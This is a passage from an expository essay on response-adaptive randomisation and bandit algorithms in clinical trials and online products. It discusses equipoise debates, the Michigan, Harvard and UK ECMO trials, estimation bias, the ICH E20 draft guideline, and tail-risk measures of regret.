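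The design with the most statistical power for comparing A and B gives 49.5% of people the better option and 50.5% the worse one. Maximising power gives more people the worse option whenever the two success rates add up to more than 100%.

The same simulations suggest why the two camps disagree. In the trial with 654 people, a rule aimed at Yuan and Yin's ratio produced 199 successes, three more than the equal split, while Thompson sampling produced 24 more than the split did. Rules that protect the comparison between two treatments prevent few failures, because preventing many means giving one of the treatments to few people. Lee, Chen and Yin (2012), in *Worth Adapting?*, found that at fixed error rates equal randomisation generally led to fewer failures, while adaptation led to a higher response rate. Adaptation could do better on both when the treatments differed greatly. Early stopping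 quickly narrowed the gap between the methods, because a shorter trial leaves less time for the assignment probabilities to change.

### Trials with several treatments

When a trial compares several treatments, moving people away from a poor one can strengthen the comparison that matters. Suppose that options C and D each succeed for 30% of people and join A and B in a trial of 1,000. An equal split gives each option to 250 people and loses 175 successes. If the designer instead gives each option to 50 people, correctly sets C and D aside, and divides the other 800 between A and B, the loss falls to 75. The power to tell A from B also rises, from about 62% to 86%, because each now has 450 people. (These figures ignore any correction for testing several options.)

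Dropping options at a planned interim analysis, as in this example, gets much of the benefit without continuous adaptation. Robertson and colleagues describe response-adaptive randomisation as an intermediate choice that assigns fewer people to a weak treatment without dropping that treatment. They cite simulations where only one treatment was effective and response-adaptive randomisation had more power than designs that drop treatments in stages, but they consider the general comparison unsettled.

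When a trial compares several treatments, the results also depend on what it is meant to find out. In simulated five-arm trials that Robertson and colleagues review, common adaptive methods were much less likely than an equal split to select superior treatments. A different method raised the power to detect any difference among three treatments by 2 to 4 percentage points. Each new treatment is compared with the control group, so a shortage of controls weakens every comparison. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* therefore suggests giving the control a fixed, relatively high share of participants and adapting only the shares of the other treatments. With two arms, it suggests a fixed ratio or tightly restricted adaptation.

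### What equipoise permits

Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman argued in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?* (2015) that adaptation lacks its claimed ethical advantage in two-arm trials. The extra participants and costs that adaptation requires matter morally as well as statistically, and the people with the worst prognosis may be unable to wait until the odds of being assigned the better treatment improve. Their argument is strong when taking part is burdensome or when patients elsewhere are waiting for the result. It is weaker when both treatments are already in ordinary use, because the extra participants would have received one of them anyway.

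Berry replied that some trials that assess safety as well as benefit can need fewer participants with a 4:1 ratio than with a 1:1 ratio. Sim answered that this supports unequal randomisation, which a designer can set in advance, but gives no reason to keep changing the ratio during the trial.

Another objection would apply even if adaptation were efficient. The clinical researcher Scott Saxman argues that equipoise, the uncertainty that justifies assigning treatment by chance, ends when the first results shift the probabilities. After that, he argues, researchers knowingly give some people a treatment that looks inferior. London (2018) replies in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* that this argument treats the trial as a single person with a single set of beliefs. Clinical equipoise instead depends on disagreement among experts,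 who change their minds at different speeds.

London's argument starts from the earlier test of competent care. If some experts may give B to all their patients, a trial may assign B with any probability, such as 50% or 20%. New results can persuade some of B's supporters but not all, so B can remain permissible after the trial changes its probabilities. London suggests thinking of the probabilities as the shares of experts who favor each treatment in an ideal health system. A participant's 20% chance of getting B then corresponds to a patient's chance of meeting a doctor in that system who recommends it.

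If the trial stopped at the first sign that A was better, B's remaining supporters would keep prescribing B outside the trial, where nobody would learn from the results. London's critics could answer that the medical community as a whole now favours A, because its members favour A on average. London replies that no individual expert has to accept the average opinion, and that a community that converges too quickly may settle on a wrong answer. Somebody must still decide when a minority is too small or too unreasonable to count, and London acknowledges that this is an unsolved problem for every version of equipoise.

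The comparison with expert communities fits Thompson sampling badly at the start. In the worked example, two patients were enough to move 83% of assignments to B, and no community of doctors would change so much on that evidence. A designer could start both options at Beta(20, 20), as if each had a long record split evenly between success and failure. After the same two results, B would then get only about 59% of the next assignments. London says that a design should represent sceptics as well as enthusiasts, so a reviewer who accepts this defence should ask whose opinions the starting distributions reflect.

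London's argument shows that adaptation is permissible, but it gives little reason to adapt. Any mixture of permissible treatments passes the test, including an equal split or one that favours the treatment with the worse record. London explicitly leaves the question of efficiency open.

### Sim's case against a partial response

Sim accepts that London's view avoids most of the conflict with equipoise, and criticizes people who defend adaptation on other grounds. These defenders argue that early results already disturb equipoise, so participants' welfare requires changing the probabilities of assignment. But raising the chance of getting the treatment that seems better from 50% to 80% still leaves one person in five with the treatment that seems worse. Sim asks why the same evidence isn't a reason to stop the trial, or to switch people already on the worse-seeming treatment to the other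 one.

Defenders can say that most participants benefit, but Sim replies that this appeals to collective rather than individual ethics. Still, responding only partly to the evidence is not irrational, because the evidence is incomplete. In the worked example, treating B as the proven winner after two people would have meant abandoning A, the better option. Continuing to try A makes sense because later people benefit.

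Sim also argues that adaptation does poorly even by the standard of collective ethics, because a larger trial may put more people on the worse treatment even if a smaller share receive it. This cannot happen with a fixed ratio that favours the better treatment if the power stays the same. Adding people to A lets the trial use fewer on B, as in the earlier table. It could happen in an adaptive trial, because the ratio varies and sometimes moves the wrong way. But in Zhu and colleagues' simulations with success rates of 20% and 35%, tempered Thompson sampling put about 69 people on the worse treatment, compared with 110 under the equal split. Sim's warning therefore needs a simulation of each trial to support it.

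Another concern is fairness, because later participants have better odds of getting the better treatment than early ones, who may be equally ill but have only roughly even odds. Early participants still do no worse on average than they would under equal randomisation, and removing the later advantage would not help them. The unfairness is more serious if the sponsor uses the average benefit to persuade the earliest people to join, since they will hardly share in it.

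Sim's argument about consent does not depend on a theory of equipoise. Participants often believe that a trial chooses their treatment to suit their own needs, a mistake called the therapeutic misconception. Telling them that their odds of getting each treatment change with the results may reinforce this mistake, even though the system responds to the group's results and not to their individual condition. Sim also thinks that if the evidence is good enough to justify changing the odds, researchers should tell new and existing participants about it. In some trials that would reveal which treatment is ahead and affect how people behave or report their symptoms.

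### A divided profession

People who design trials also disagree about these questions. *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials* (Legocki, Meurer and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 53 people involved in planning trials for neurological emergencies, who rated the ethical advantages and disadvantages of adaptive trials for patients, researchers and society on a 100-point scale. The six consultant statisticians and five academic statisticians gave opposite answers on five of the six ratings, with no overlap between the main ranges of their scores. The consultants saw definite or probable benefits to patients and no definite disadvantages, while the academics doubted the benefits and thought disadvantages were probable or definite.

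Legocki and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different designs in mind. The consultants specialised in adaptive trials with clear rules, while the academics may have been thinking of a wider range of changes and of what goes wrong when people run a trial. The consultants also had a professional interest in the method. The survey included only 11 statisticians, and its questions were about adaptive trials in general, so it can't show how common either view is or settle whether response-adaptive randomisation is ethical. A reviewer could still reasonably ask for advice from someone who doesn't design such systems for a living.

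### A product that serves everyone

The argument from larger trials is much weaker when a product serves everyone who arrives. If 654 people will use it this week whatever the assignment rule, giving more of them the better option always means fewer expected failures. With success rates of 25% and 35%, the operator can expect to lose about 9 successes with Thompson sampling and 33 with an equal split. The operator also doesn't need to offer better odds to attract participants if people come for the service and not for the experiment.

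An operator would more realistically run a short equal test and then switch to the winner than split people equally for ever. In the earlier calculation for A and B, testing each option on 100 people cut the loss from 50 successes per 1,000 people, under a permanent equal split, to about 16. Much of the apparent gain from adaptation therefore comes from ending the test. Thompson sampling is more useful when there are many candidate versions, or when the operator knows too little about the gap between them to choose a test size in advance.

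If the company will also use the result in a second product, that product's users are like the patients outside a trial. A slower comparison makes them wait longer for the result, and the first product's regret does not include what they lose by waiting.

Some ethical objections are easier to answer for a deployed system than for a trial. An operator can move everyone to A, including people who have been using B, as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Doing so in a trial would damage the comparison. Switching helps only people who return, however, and frequent switching may annoy users or make their outcomes harder to interpret.

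London's condition also applies here, but a product may have no established expert community to judge which options are acceptable, so the operator has to appoint reviewers who are free to reject options. Consent is also often weaker than in a trial, because a patient can decline to take part and still receive ordinary care, while a user may have no way to get a stable version of the product. Offering a stable version would give users a choice, and briefly explaining that the system sometimes tries options with weaker records would tell them what they are choosing.

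Missing outcomes can undo the benefit of adaptation. Robertson and colleagues report simulations in which Thompson-type rules assigned more people to the option with missing data. Filling the gaps with the average result largely corrected this, but the method assumes that outcomes did not go missing because they were bad. Users who get a poor answer may leave. If B succeeds for 50 of every 100 people and half of its failures go unrecorded, the system has 50 successes and 25 failures on record, an apparent success rate of 67%. If A's results are complete, B looks better than A, and the adaptive rule will steadily send more people to it. Filling the gaps with B's average would keep the same 67%, so the operator has to find out what happened to a sample of the people who left.

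## Keeping enough evidence to settle the question

A low-regret rule collects little evidence about the options it abandons. This may not matter to an operator who only has to serve the next person well, but it matters much more when the result has to convince people who did not run the system, as doctors at the University of Michigan found in 1985.

### The Michigan urn

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over the work of the heart and lungs. It draws blood from the body, passes it across a membrane that supplies oxygen, and returns it to the aorta. In the late 1970s doctors began using it for newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension, in which too little blood flows through the lungs. Babies with severe cases often died within days, but many were otherwise healthy and were likely to do well if they survived. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great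 Benefit*, recounts that some hospitals reported survival above 80% with ECMO in babies they believed had a 20% chance or less without it. None of the hospitals' studies had a comparison group treated at the same time.

Robert Bartlett and colleagues at Michigan wanted such a comparison, but they did not want to keep assigning babies by chance as evidence grew that one treatment was better. They used a randomised form of the "play-the-winner" rule, the strategy Robbins described for coins of staying after a success and switching after a failure. The randomised form works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. Each baby gets the treatment on the ball drawn, and the ball goes back. The urn then gains a ball for the same treatment if the baby survives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies.

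| Baby | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | ECMO | Survived |
| 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 1 | 83% to 90% | ECMO | All survived |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |

The trial reached its planned size with the tenth baby. Two more babies then got ECMO and survived, so in the published results, all 11 babies given ECMO survived and the one given conventional care died.

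The rule could easily produce such a lopsided result. If ECMO always saved the baby and conventional care never did, every outcome would add an ECMO ball. A direct calculation shows that the rule would then give conventional care to two of ten babies on average, and to at most one of the ten in about 36% of trials.

### Why the result convinced so few

The Michigan team had planned the trial to choose a treatment. They calculated that ten babies would give at least a 95% chance of selecting the better treatment if the two survival rates differed by at least 40 percentage points. A designer who cares only about simple regret would accept that. But doctors elsewhere wanted to know how babies like these fared without ECMO, and the trial provided almost no evidence about that. Only one baby received conventional care, so the exact 95% confidence interval for survival under that treatment runs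 from zero to 97.5%.

That baby was also the sickest in the study, as Ware reports. The Michigan team said that past survival at their hospital was 20% or less, but gave no data. Another centre reported, in a paper published alongside theirs, that all 15 of its babies with the condition had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

The statistical tests were no more decisive. If one of the 12 babies was going to die whatever the treatment, an ordinary test that ignores the urn gives a 1 in 12 chance (8.3%) that it was the baby on conventional care. The statistician L. J. Wei took the urn into account and calculated an exact one-sided p-value of 0.051. Holding all 12 outcomes fixed and rerunning the urn for every baby gives the same figure, because all 11 survivors end up on ECMO in 5.1% of runs. In a quarter of those runs, however, the baby who dies also gets ECMO, so the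 test treats a trial with no conventional care to compare against as equally strong evidence.

A harsher criticism, from Ware and a colleague, Michael Epstein, was that the design would pick the new treatment half the time if both were equally good. Berry (1989), who quotes them in *Comment*, replied that this false positive rate has nothing to do with the trial's actual results. It would still be 50% if the urn had happened to assign equal numbers to each treatment and every baby on one had died while every baby on the other had lived. The reply is correct, but only one baby in the trial received conventional care, so Berry's case for ECMO had to rest mainly on patients outside the trial.

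### The Harvard trial

Ware and medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals in Boston reviewed the evidence in 1985 and decided that it did not justify routine use of ECMO. They worried about brain haemorrhage and later disability, but they expected ECMO to work. In 1982 and 1983, 13 babies with severe disease at their hospitals had all received conventional care, and 11 had died.

Their design limited the number of deaths on each treatment. The trial began by randomising babies in blocks of four, two to each treatment. As soon as four babies had died on one treatment, randomisation would end and every later baby would get the other. The trial would continue until the second treatment also had four deaths, or enough survivors to establish that it was better.

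The limit of four deaths was a compromise. If survival was 20% with conventional care and 80% with ECMO, the design had 77% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level. A limit of three would have reduced the power to 55%, and a limit of five would have raised it only to 84%.

The first baby entered the trial in February 1986. After 19 babies, four of the ten on conventional care had died and all nine on ECMO had survived. The investigators then gave ECMO to 20 more, of whom 19 survived, and ended the trial in July 1988. In total, 28 of 29 babies survived with ECMO and six of ten survived without it. Ware concluded that ECMO increased survival, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of 13 percentage points for the difference.

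The investigators had expected 20% of these babies to survive with conventional care, but 60% did. The Michigan trial had failed to show how well babies did with that care. The groups behind the 20% and 60% figures were both small, and Ware admits that the historical group, which gave the 20% estimate, was biased because the team had searched the records for a subgroup with high mortality.

The stopping rule limited the number of deaths on each treatment, which protected the babies but ignored how many had received each treatment. Berry illustrated the problem with a hypothetical result. Six of the first ten babies in the real trial got conventional care and four got ECMO. If four of the six and three of the four had died, the rule would have ended randomisation and given every later baby ECMO, even though conventional care had the higher survival rate.

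### Was the Harvard trial ethical?

Berry thought the trial should never have taken place, and that ethics should take priority over science when the two conflict. In Berry's view, the earlier results with ECMO, together with records of babies treated without it, already carried more weight than the new trial would. The investigators expected more deaths on conventional care. Berry also rejected the defence that experts still disagreed. Some experts always do, Berry argued, and a minority opinion does not entitle doctors to give treatment they think is bad.

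Ware defended the trial by arguing that the old evidence was too weak and the new technology too dangerous for doctors to adopt it on trust. Clinical equipoise still existed in 1985, and the trial's design limited the harm. A conventional trial with ten babies per group would have had about the same statistical power under the planning assumptions, but the team rejected it because eight or more babies on conventional care might have died.

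Some of Ware's colleagues made the opposite criticism, that randomisation should have continued after the fourth death. The comparison of the first 19 babies had a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ware replied by calculating the probability, at that point, that ECMO was the worse treatment. It was 1% if the calculation ignored the historical records and started from equal chances that ECMO was better, equal or worse. With those records, it was 0.04%. Ware thought it hard to defend assigning another baby to conventional care at those odds.

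The result supports Ware on one point. Berry wanted to compare ECMO with past patients, using the 11 deaths among the 13 historical babies and the one death among the 29 who got ECMO. In the trial itself, four of the ten babies on conventional care died, so the historical comparison would have greatly exaggerated the benefit. Berry observed that the Michigan babies had generally been sicker, which may explain why conventional care did worse there, but it is also a reason to be wary of applying one hospital's records to another. Still, ECMO did better in both comparisons, which was what doctors needed to know to treat the next baby.

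Berry's objection to the consent procedure is harder to answer. Both trials used "randomised consent", in which doctors ask for permission only after the assignment, and only from parents whose baby was assigned the new treatment. The aim was to spare frightened parents a decision about surgery their child might not get. The investigators therefore did not tell the parents of the ten Harvard babies on conventional care that ECMO was a possibility. Ware says this raises "difficult questions", though two review boards had approved the design. Berry thought the parents should have had all the information and chosen for themselves. Most would probably have chosen ECMO, which would have left the trial with very little evidence about conventional care.

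### The UK trial and the cost of delay

The argument continued after the Harvard trial. *Pediatric ECMO Research*, a review by Bembea, Hoskote and Guerguerian (2018), says that both American trials led to controversy over their randomisation and consent. In the 1990s, British investigators ran a larger trial. They randomly assigned newborns with severe respiratory failure either to referral to one of five ECMO centres, which would consider them for the treatment, or to continued intensive care at the original hospital. The trial stopped early because more babies survived in the ECMO group.

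This trial tested a policy of referral, so its result includes the effect of moving a baby to a specialist centre. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* (Bin Faheem, Ul Ain and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later review of four trials in newborns found that 77% survived with ECMO and 44% with conventional care. At those rates, about one more baby dies for every three who get conventional care instead of ECMO.

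The low regret of the first trial may have led to more deaths in the later ones. If the two treatments' death rates differed by 33 percentage points, splitting Michigan's first ten babies equally would have caused about 1.3 more expected deaths than the urn did. At Harvard, four of the ten babies on conventional care died, and ECMO's record in the same trial suggests that fewer than one would have died on ECMO. So if a more balanced trial at Michigan had made the Harvard trial unnecessary, it would have saved two or three babies overall.

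But splitting ten babies equally would probably not have made it unnecessary. Even if all five on ECMO had lived, at least four of the other five would have had to die for the difference to be statistically significant. With 44% survival on conventional care, the chance of that is about 27%. A trial would have needed about 30 babies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the true gap, and about ten of the babies on conventional care would have died when ECMO would have saved them.

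The three actual trials together passed that total once the UK trial had given conventional care to about 20 babies, and it must have done so, because it was much larger than Harvard's. So fewer babies would probably have died in one decisive trial in 1985 than died in the three trials. Babies outside the trials would also have benefited if hospitals had adopted ECMO sooner. But some doctors would have demanded a second trial whatever the Michigan trial had found, and questions about long-term disability would have remained. The urn saved one or two babies at Michigan but left the question open, and babies died in the later trials that were run to answer it.

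Berry would blame the profession for refusing to believe anything but a randomised trial. That may be right, but a designer has to work with other people's standard of proof. If they will demand a balanced comparison before changing what they do, regret should cover the later studies needed to provide one.

### Too few observations, and biased ones

Online-learning systems usually serve far more people than the ECMO trials did, but a good learning rule can still leave the worse option poorly measured. If options A and B again have success rates of 60% and 50%, a rule with the lowest possible long-run regret gives B to about 680 of the first million people. From those results, we could estimate B's success rate to within about 3.8 percentage points with 95% confidence, compared with 0.14 points under an equal split.

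The estimate will probably also be too low. Suppose B succeeds for 50% of people, and a rule tries it on one person, then on a second only if the first trial succeeds. B's recorded success rate will be zero half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time, for an average of 37.5%. The average is too low because a failure ends the testing before more results can offset it, while a success leads to another trial, which tends to correct any overestimate. Rules that give B more trials before abandoning it have a smaller bias of the same kind.

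Analysts can remove this bias if they know the probability of each assignment. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) describes a standard method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each outcome by the person's probability of getting the option they got. If somebody had a 20% chance of getting B and it succeeded, the success counts five times, to make up for similar people who got A. The estimate is then right on average. But it becomes very unstable when the probabilities are small, because a single success at a probability of 1% counts 100 times. If the rule no longer assigns anyone to B, the probability is zero and no weighting can correct the estimate.

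Adaptation can also make estimates more accurate if it is designed to do so. Lin and colleagues study a design that first splits people equally, then assigns more of them to the options whose outcomes vary most. If one option's outcomes have three times the standard deviation of the other's, the ideal division reduces the total squared error by 20% compared with an equal split. For A and B, the gain would be almost zero because the ideal division is nearly equal.

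### When the people change during the study

Changes over time can make two equally good options look different. Suppose treatments A and B are equally effective and 1,000 people take part. The first 500 are seriously ill, and 40% of them recover on either treatment. The next 500 are less ill, and 60% recover on either treatment. The system splits the first 500 equally between A and B. A takes a small lead by chance, so the system gives A to 80% of the next 500.

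A then has 250 people from the harder period and 400 from the easier one, so its expected recovery rate is 52.3%. B has 250 and 100, so its expected rate is 45.7%. An ordinary test would find a significant difference in about half of such trials, although the treatments are equally effective. If the later people were sicker instead, A would look worse. Equal randomisation avoids both errors because each treatment gets the same mixture of early and late patients.

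The second phase of the Harvard trial had a related weakness, because all 20 babies got ECMO and there was no comparison group from the same period. Ware found that these babies were older at entry than the 19 in the first phase, presumably because more of them had been transferred from other hospitals. The team kept the same entry criteria and procedures throughout to limit such differences, but could not rule out unmeasured ones.

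This problem is likely in online systems because their users change over time. Weekend users differ from weekday users, and people who join after a publicity campaign differ from those who came before. Lin and colleagues mention an experiment at Netflix that adaptively allocated about 125,000 visitors over two months, which is long enough for the audience to change. The simplest remedy is to compare options only within the same period. In the example, the two options then tie at 40% in the first period and at 60% in the second. This remedy works only if both options still have enough people in every period.

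### The draft ICH guideline

Regulators' latest advice on adaptive assignment is in *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common standards for drug regulators and companies. It deals mainly with confirmatory trials, which are meant to show that a treatment works. Section 4.5 accepts that response-adaptive randomisation may expose fewer participants to an inferior treatment, but calls its susceptibility to bias and false positives under time trends "perhaps most concerning".

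It also describes a danger that is easy to miss when calculating regret. If the rule adapts only to how well the treatments work, it may assign too few people to one that works slightly less well but is much safer. The trial would then have too little evidence to show that the safer treatment was better overall.

Sponsors using the method must specify it in advance, justify it, and say how they will deal with time trends. One approach in the draft is to change the assignment probabilities only once or a few times, and to combine the results from each stage with weights fixed beforehand. Another is a re-randomisation test, which reruns the assignment rule on the recorded outcomes, much like the test Wei applied to the Michigan urn. According to the draft, an adaptive design with such a test may have less power than a fixed one. Sponsors should also hide the current probabilities as far as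 possible, since anyone who knows them can guess which treatment is ahead. The draft discourages the simple play-the-winner rule, which has no urn, because staff can predict the next assignment.

In a published response, Cambridge's MRC Biostatistics Unit argued that the draft neglects participants' welfare, and proposed that sponsors justify an adaptive design partly by measures such as how many people get inferior treatments. The unit was wrong to complain that the word "participant" is virtually absent. The draft uses it throughout, and lists ethical advantages first among the benefits of adaptation. But the main objection has substance, because the draft's examples of what sponsors should compare between designs include power, expected sample size and the reliability of adaptation decisions, but not how participants fare.

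The MRC unit's randomisation group also calls section 4.5 "unduly conservative" and thinks it covertly refers to the "infamous ECMO trial". The group wants the guideline to name situations where the case for adaptation is strongest, such as rare diseases with a treatment that may be dramatically effective. It correctly adds that time trends can distort other adaptive trials too, but rules that keep changing the randomisation probabilities are especially vulnerable to these trends, as the group partly concedes.

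Many trials keep the control group's share constant, which reduces the risk of a false positive but does not remove it. In the earlier example, suppose a control and two equally good treatments each get a third of the first 500 people. The control keeps its third of the next 500, while one treatment's share rises to half. That treatment's expected recovery rate is 52%, against 50% for the control, because a larger share of its patients come from the later period, when recovery is more likely. Analysts still have to compare people from the same period.

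*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a different complaint from drug companies and European industry groups, who object to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than fixed ones. The MRC unit agrees that both should face the same scrutiny, which is fair because splitting participants equally between treatments can harm those given the worse one.

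The June 2025 draft of E20 still appears to be the latest version. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists an annex on good clinical practice as the only final guideline adopted at the Council's mid-2026 assembly. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*, published after the next assembly in November, reports the adoption of a guideline on how long medicines keep but does not announce a final E20.

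### The price of an accurate estimate

How much regret does a given accuracy require? For a fixed design, a short calculation shows the relation. If m people get option B, the regret is the gap between the options multiplied by m, and the typical error in B's estimated success rate is its standard deviation σ divided by √m. Therefore

error × √regret = σ × √gap

The right-hand side does not depend on m. For A and B it is about 0.16, with the error written as a fraction. Halving the error requires four times as many people on B, which quadruples the regret.

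An adaptive rule cannot fully avoid this kind of conflict. David Simchi-Levi and Chonghuan Wang studied it for rules that must perform well across a range of possible success rates. According to Lin and colleagues, Simchi-Levi and Wang measured each combination of assignment rule and estimation method by its regret and by its worst error in estimating the gap between any two options. They worked out the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations where neither measure can improve without making the other worse. A designer can use the frontier to rule out wasteful combinations, but not to choose among the rest.

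Lin and colleagues make that choice explicit by combining the two losses in one objective, which the designer tries to minimise:

J = λ × (sum of the errors in all options' estimates) + (1 − λ) × (regret per person)

Each error is a root mean squared error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, says how much accuracy matters. If the designer knew the true gaps and standard deviations, the best share of people for a losing option would, for large n, be about

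[λσ ÷ (2(1 − λ) × gap)]^(2/3) ÷ n^(1/3)

The share shrinks slowly as more people arrive, and the number of people on the losing option grows like n^(2/3). Under a rule that minimises regret alone, this number grows only like the logarithm of n.

With λ at one half, the formula gives B to about 18,400 of a million people. The regret is about 1,840 successes, compared with 68 for the lowest long-run rate, but the 95% margin of error for B falls from 3.8 percentage points to 0.7. The additional loss is less than two successes per 1,000 people, which may be worthwhile if another hospital or company would otherwise have to repeat the study.

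An operator does not know the true gap in advance, but can come close to this with a simple rule that Lin and colleagues propose. The system sometimes gives person t an option chosen to improve the estimate, with a probability that shrinks like 1/t^(1/3), and otherwise follows an ordinary learning rule such as Thompson sampling. If the probability is exactly 1/t^(1/3), the thousandth person has a 10% chance of getting an option chosen this way, and the millionth has a 1% chance. For large n, J then falls at the same rate as if the designer had known everything.

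Choosing λ is an ethical decision. When λ is one half, the objective gives equal weight to one percentage point of estimation error and one lost success per 100 people served. The formula leaves out how many people outside the system will rely on the estimate and what they will do with it. Raising λ to 0.9 would give B to about 78,000 people and lose about 7,800 successes. Before approving that, a reviewer should ask who needs B's success rate so precisely, and whether a less precise figure would change anyone's decision.

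### Keeping every option in use

A simpler way to preserve evidence is to keep every assignment probability away from 0 and 1. Oralytics, a dental-health app whose learning algorithm ran in a trial, did this. The table shows the losses from such limits for A and B with 1,000 people, if the system gives A the highest permitted probability from the start. Power is for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

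| Lowest permitted probability | People on B | Lost successes | Power to tell A from B | Largest weight on one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal split) | 500 | 50 | 89% | 2 |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 72% | 5 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 48% | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 100 |

A real system would lose somewhat more, because it must first find out which option is better. A minimum of 20% keeps most of the equal split's statistical power with less than half the loss. With a minimum of 1%, the estimates can formally be corrected but are almost useless in a study of this size. In a study of a million people, 1% would put 10,000 on B, which is plenty, so the minimum should depend on how many people the study will serve.

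A fixed 20% minimum for B also loses two successes per 100 people for as long as it applies, so regret keeps growing linearly. This is tolerable in a trial with a fixed end, but hard to defend in a product once the question is settled, unless success rates may change and the operator needs to keep checking.

In an app that makes many decisions about each person, such limits let analysts compare the options for any week and any type of user with enough data, even where the algorithm strongly prefers one option. The operator has to record the exact probability behind each decision when it is made, because analysts need it and a later version of the algorithm may not reproduce it. Analysts also have to account for links between one person's outcomes and for any effect of today's message on how that person responds tomorrow.

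These comparisons can show whether one option works better than another while the algorithm is running, but not whether the algorithm itself is worth having, because everyone in the comparison has it. To find that out, the operator would have to assign some people at random to a fixed schedule or to no app at all, and keep that group large enough for a useful comparison until the study ends.

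## Looking past the average loss

Regret averages over a system's possible runs, so it does not show how badly a single run could go. It also adds up losses across people, so it does not show who bears them. Two systems with the same regret can differ greatly in both respects.

### The spread between runs

Suppose again that option A succeeds for 60% of people and option B for 50%. The system tries each on 100 of 1,000 people and gives the other 800 the apparent winner. In about 92% of runs it picks A and loses 10 successes, and in about 8% it picks B and loses 90. The average loss is about 16, but no single run loses 16. A designer can see both results by simulating the system many times, but an operator who releases it gets only one.

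Ramprasath and Abdulla (2021), in *Patients-at-Risk (PaR)*, suspect that this variability is one reason researchers avoid adaptive trials. They propose reporting the number of patients on the worse treatment that a trial would exceed only once in 200 times. In one simulated design with 166 patients, three runs out of four gave the worse drug to at most half of them (83), but one run in 200 gave it to more than 110. Their alternative design cut the 1-in-200 figure from 103 to 81 in similar trials of 150 patients, with about the same power. When the drugs were much closer in effect, the figure fell only from 110 to 109, but this matters less because a patient loses little by getting the slightly worse of two similar drugs.

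### Why low average regret allows disastrous runs

Some algorithms achieve the lowest possible long-run growth in average regret, the logarithmic rate that Lai and Robbins found. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that these algorithms have heavy-tailed regret, meaning that very large losses are far more likely than they would be under a bell curve. For many continuous outcomes, such as normally distributed measurements, the chance of a regret above x is roughly

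P(R(n) > x) ≈ 1/x

for a wide range of large losses x. The formula gives the rate at which the chance shrinks, and not its exact size. If ten times as many people use the system, the chance that most of them get the worse option falls about tenfold, but the loss in such a run is ten times as large.

As with the poor final choices described earlier, the usual cause is that the best option does badly at first by chance, and the algorithm then tries it too rarely to correct its low estimate soon. Overestimating B does far less harm, because further results on B soon correct the estimate.

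Yes-or-no outcomes have a somewhat lighter tail. The chance of a regret above x then shrinks roughly like 1/x^κ, where

κ = ln(1 − best rate) ÷ ln(1 − second-best rate)

For A and B, κ is about 1.32, so serving ten times as many people makes a disastrous run about 21 times rarer. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extended this kind of analysis to a much broader range of outcomes, including any that stay between fixed limits. They give the example of clinical trials, where one high-regret run could expose many patients to an inferior treatment.

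With a million people and yes-or-no outcomes, such a run should be extremely rare if the algorithm's assumptions are correct. Fan and Glynn show how strongly this depends on those assumptions. In one of their examples, the best option succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 70%, which gives a κ of 1.34 if outcomes are independent. Now suppose that successes cluster, so that the best option succeeds 85% of the time after a success but only 60% of the time after a failure. Its overall success rate is still 80%, but κ drops to 0.76. When κ is below 1, the losses in bad runs grow faster than the runs become rarer, so average regret grows like a power of n instead of its logarithm. Outcomes could cluster in a product if the same people return many times, or if a temporary fault affects a whole day's results.

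Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. Exploring 1 + b times as much multiplies both κ and the long-run average regret by 1 + b. For A and B, doubling the exploration would raise the long-run average regret for a million people from about 68 lost successes to about 136, and κ from 1.32 to 2.64. The extra exploration also protects against some wrong assumptions. If outcomes follow a bell curve with twice the variance the algorithm assumes, average regret grows at least roughly like √n without the extra exploration and only logarithmically with it. Another 68 lost successes among a million people is a small loss for that protection.

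### Conditional value-at-risk

Financial analysts have standard measures for rare, large losses. The value-at-risk at the 95% level is the loss that only the worst 5% of cases exceed. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in those worst cases:

CVaR = E[L | L ≥ VaR]

where L is the loss and VaR is the value-at-risk. Ramprasath and Abdulla's measure is a value-at-risk, so it does not show how bad the runs beyond the limit are, while CVaR does. The table gives both the average and the CVaR for several ways of choosing between A and B for 1,000 people.

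| Design | Average lost successes | Average in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people per option, then commit | 16 | 90 |
| 200 people per option, then commit | 21 | 46 |
| Vogel's rule, lead of 10 | 11 | 51 |
| Vogel's rule, lead of 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Equal split throughout | 50 | 50 |

Doubling the test from 100 to 200 people per option loses about five more successes on average but halves the loss in the worst runs. The equal split has the most predictable loss, but in the worst runs it protects people no better than two of the adaptive designs. The cut-off for the worst runs also matters. Vogel's rule looks similar with required leads of 10 and 20 in the worst 5% of runs, but in the worst 1% it loses more than 90 successes with a lead of 10 and about 51 with a lead of 20.

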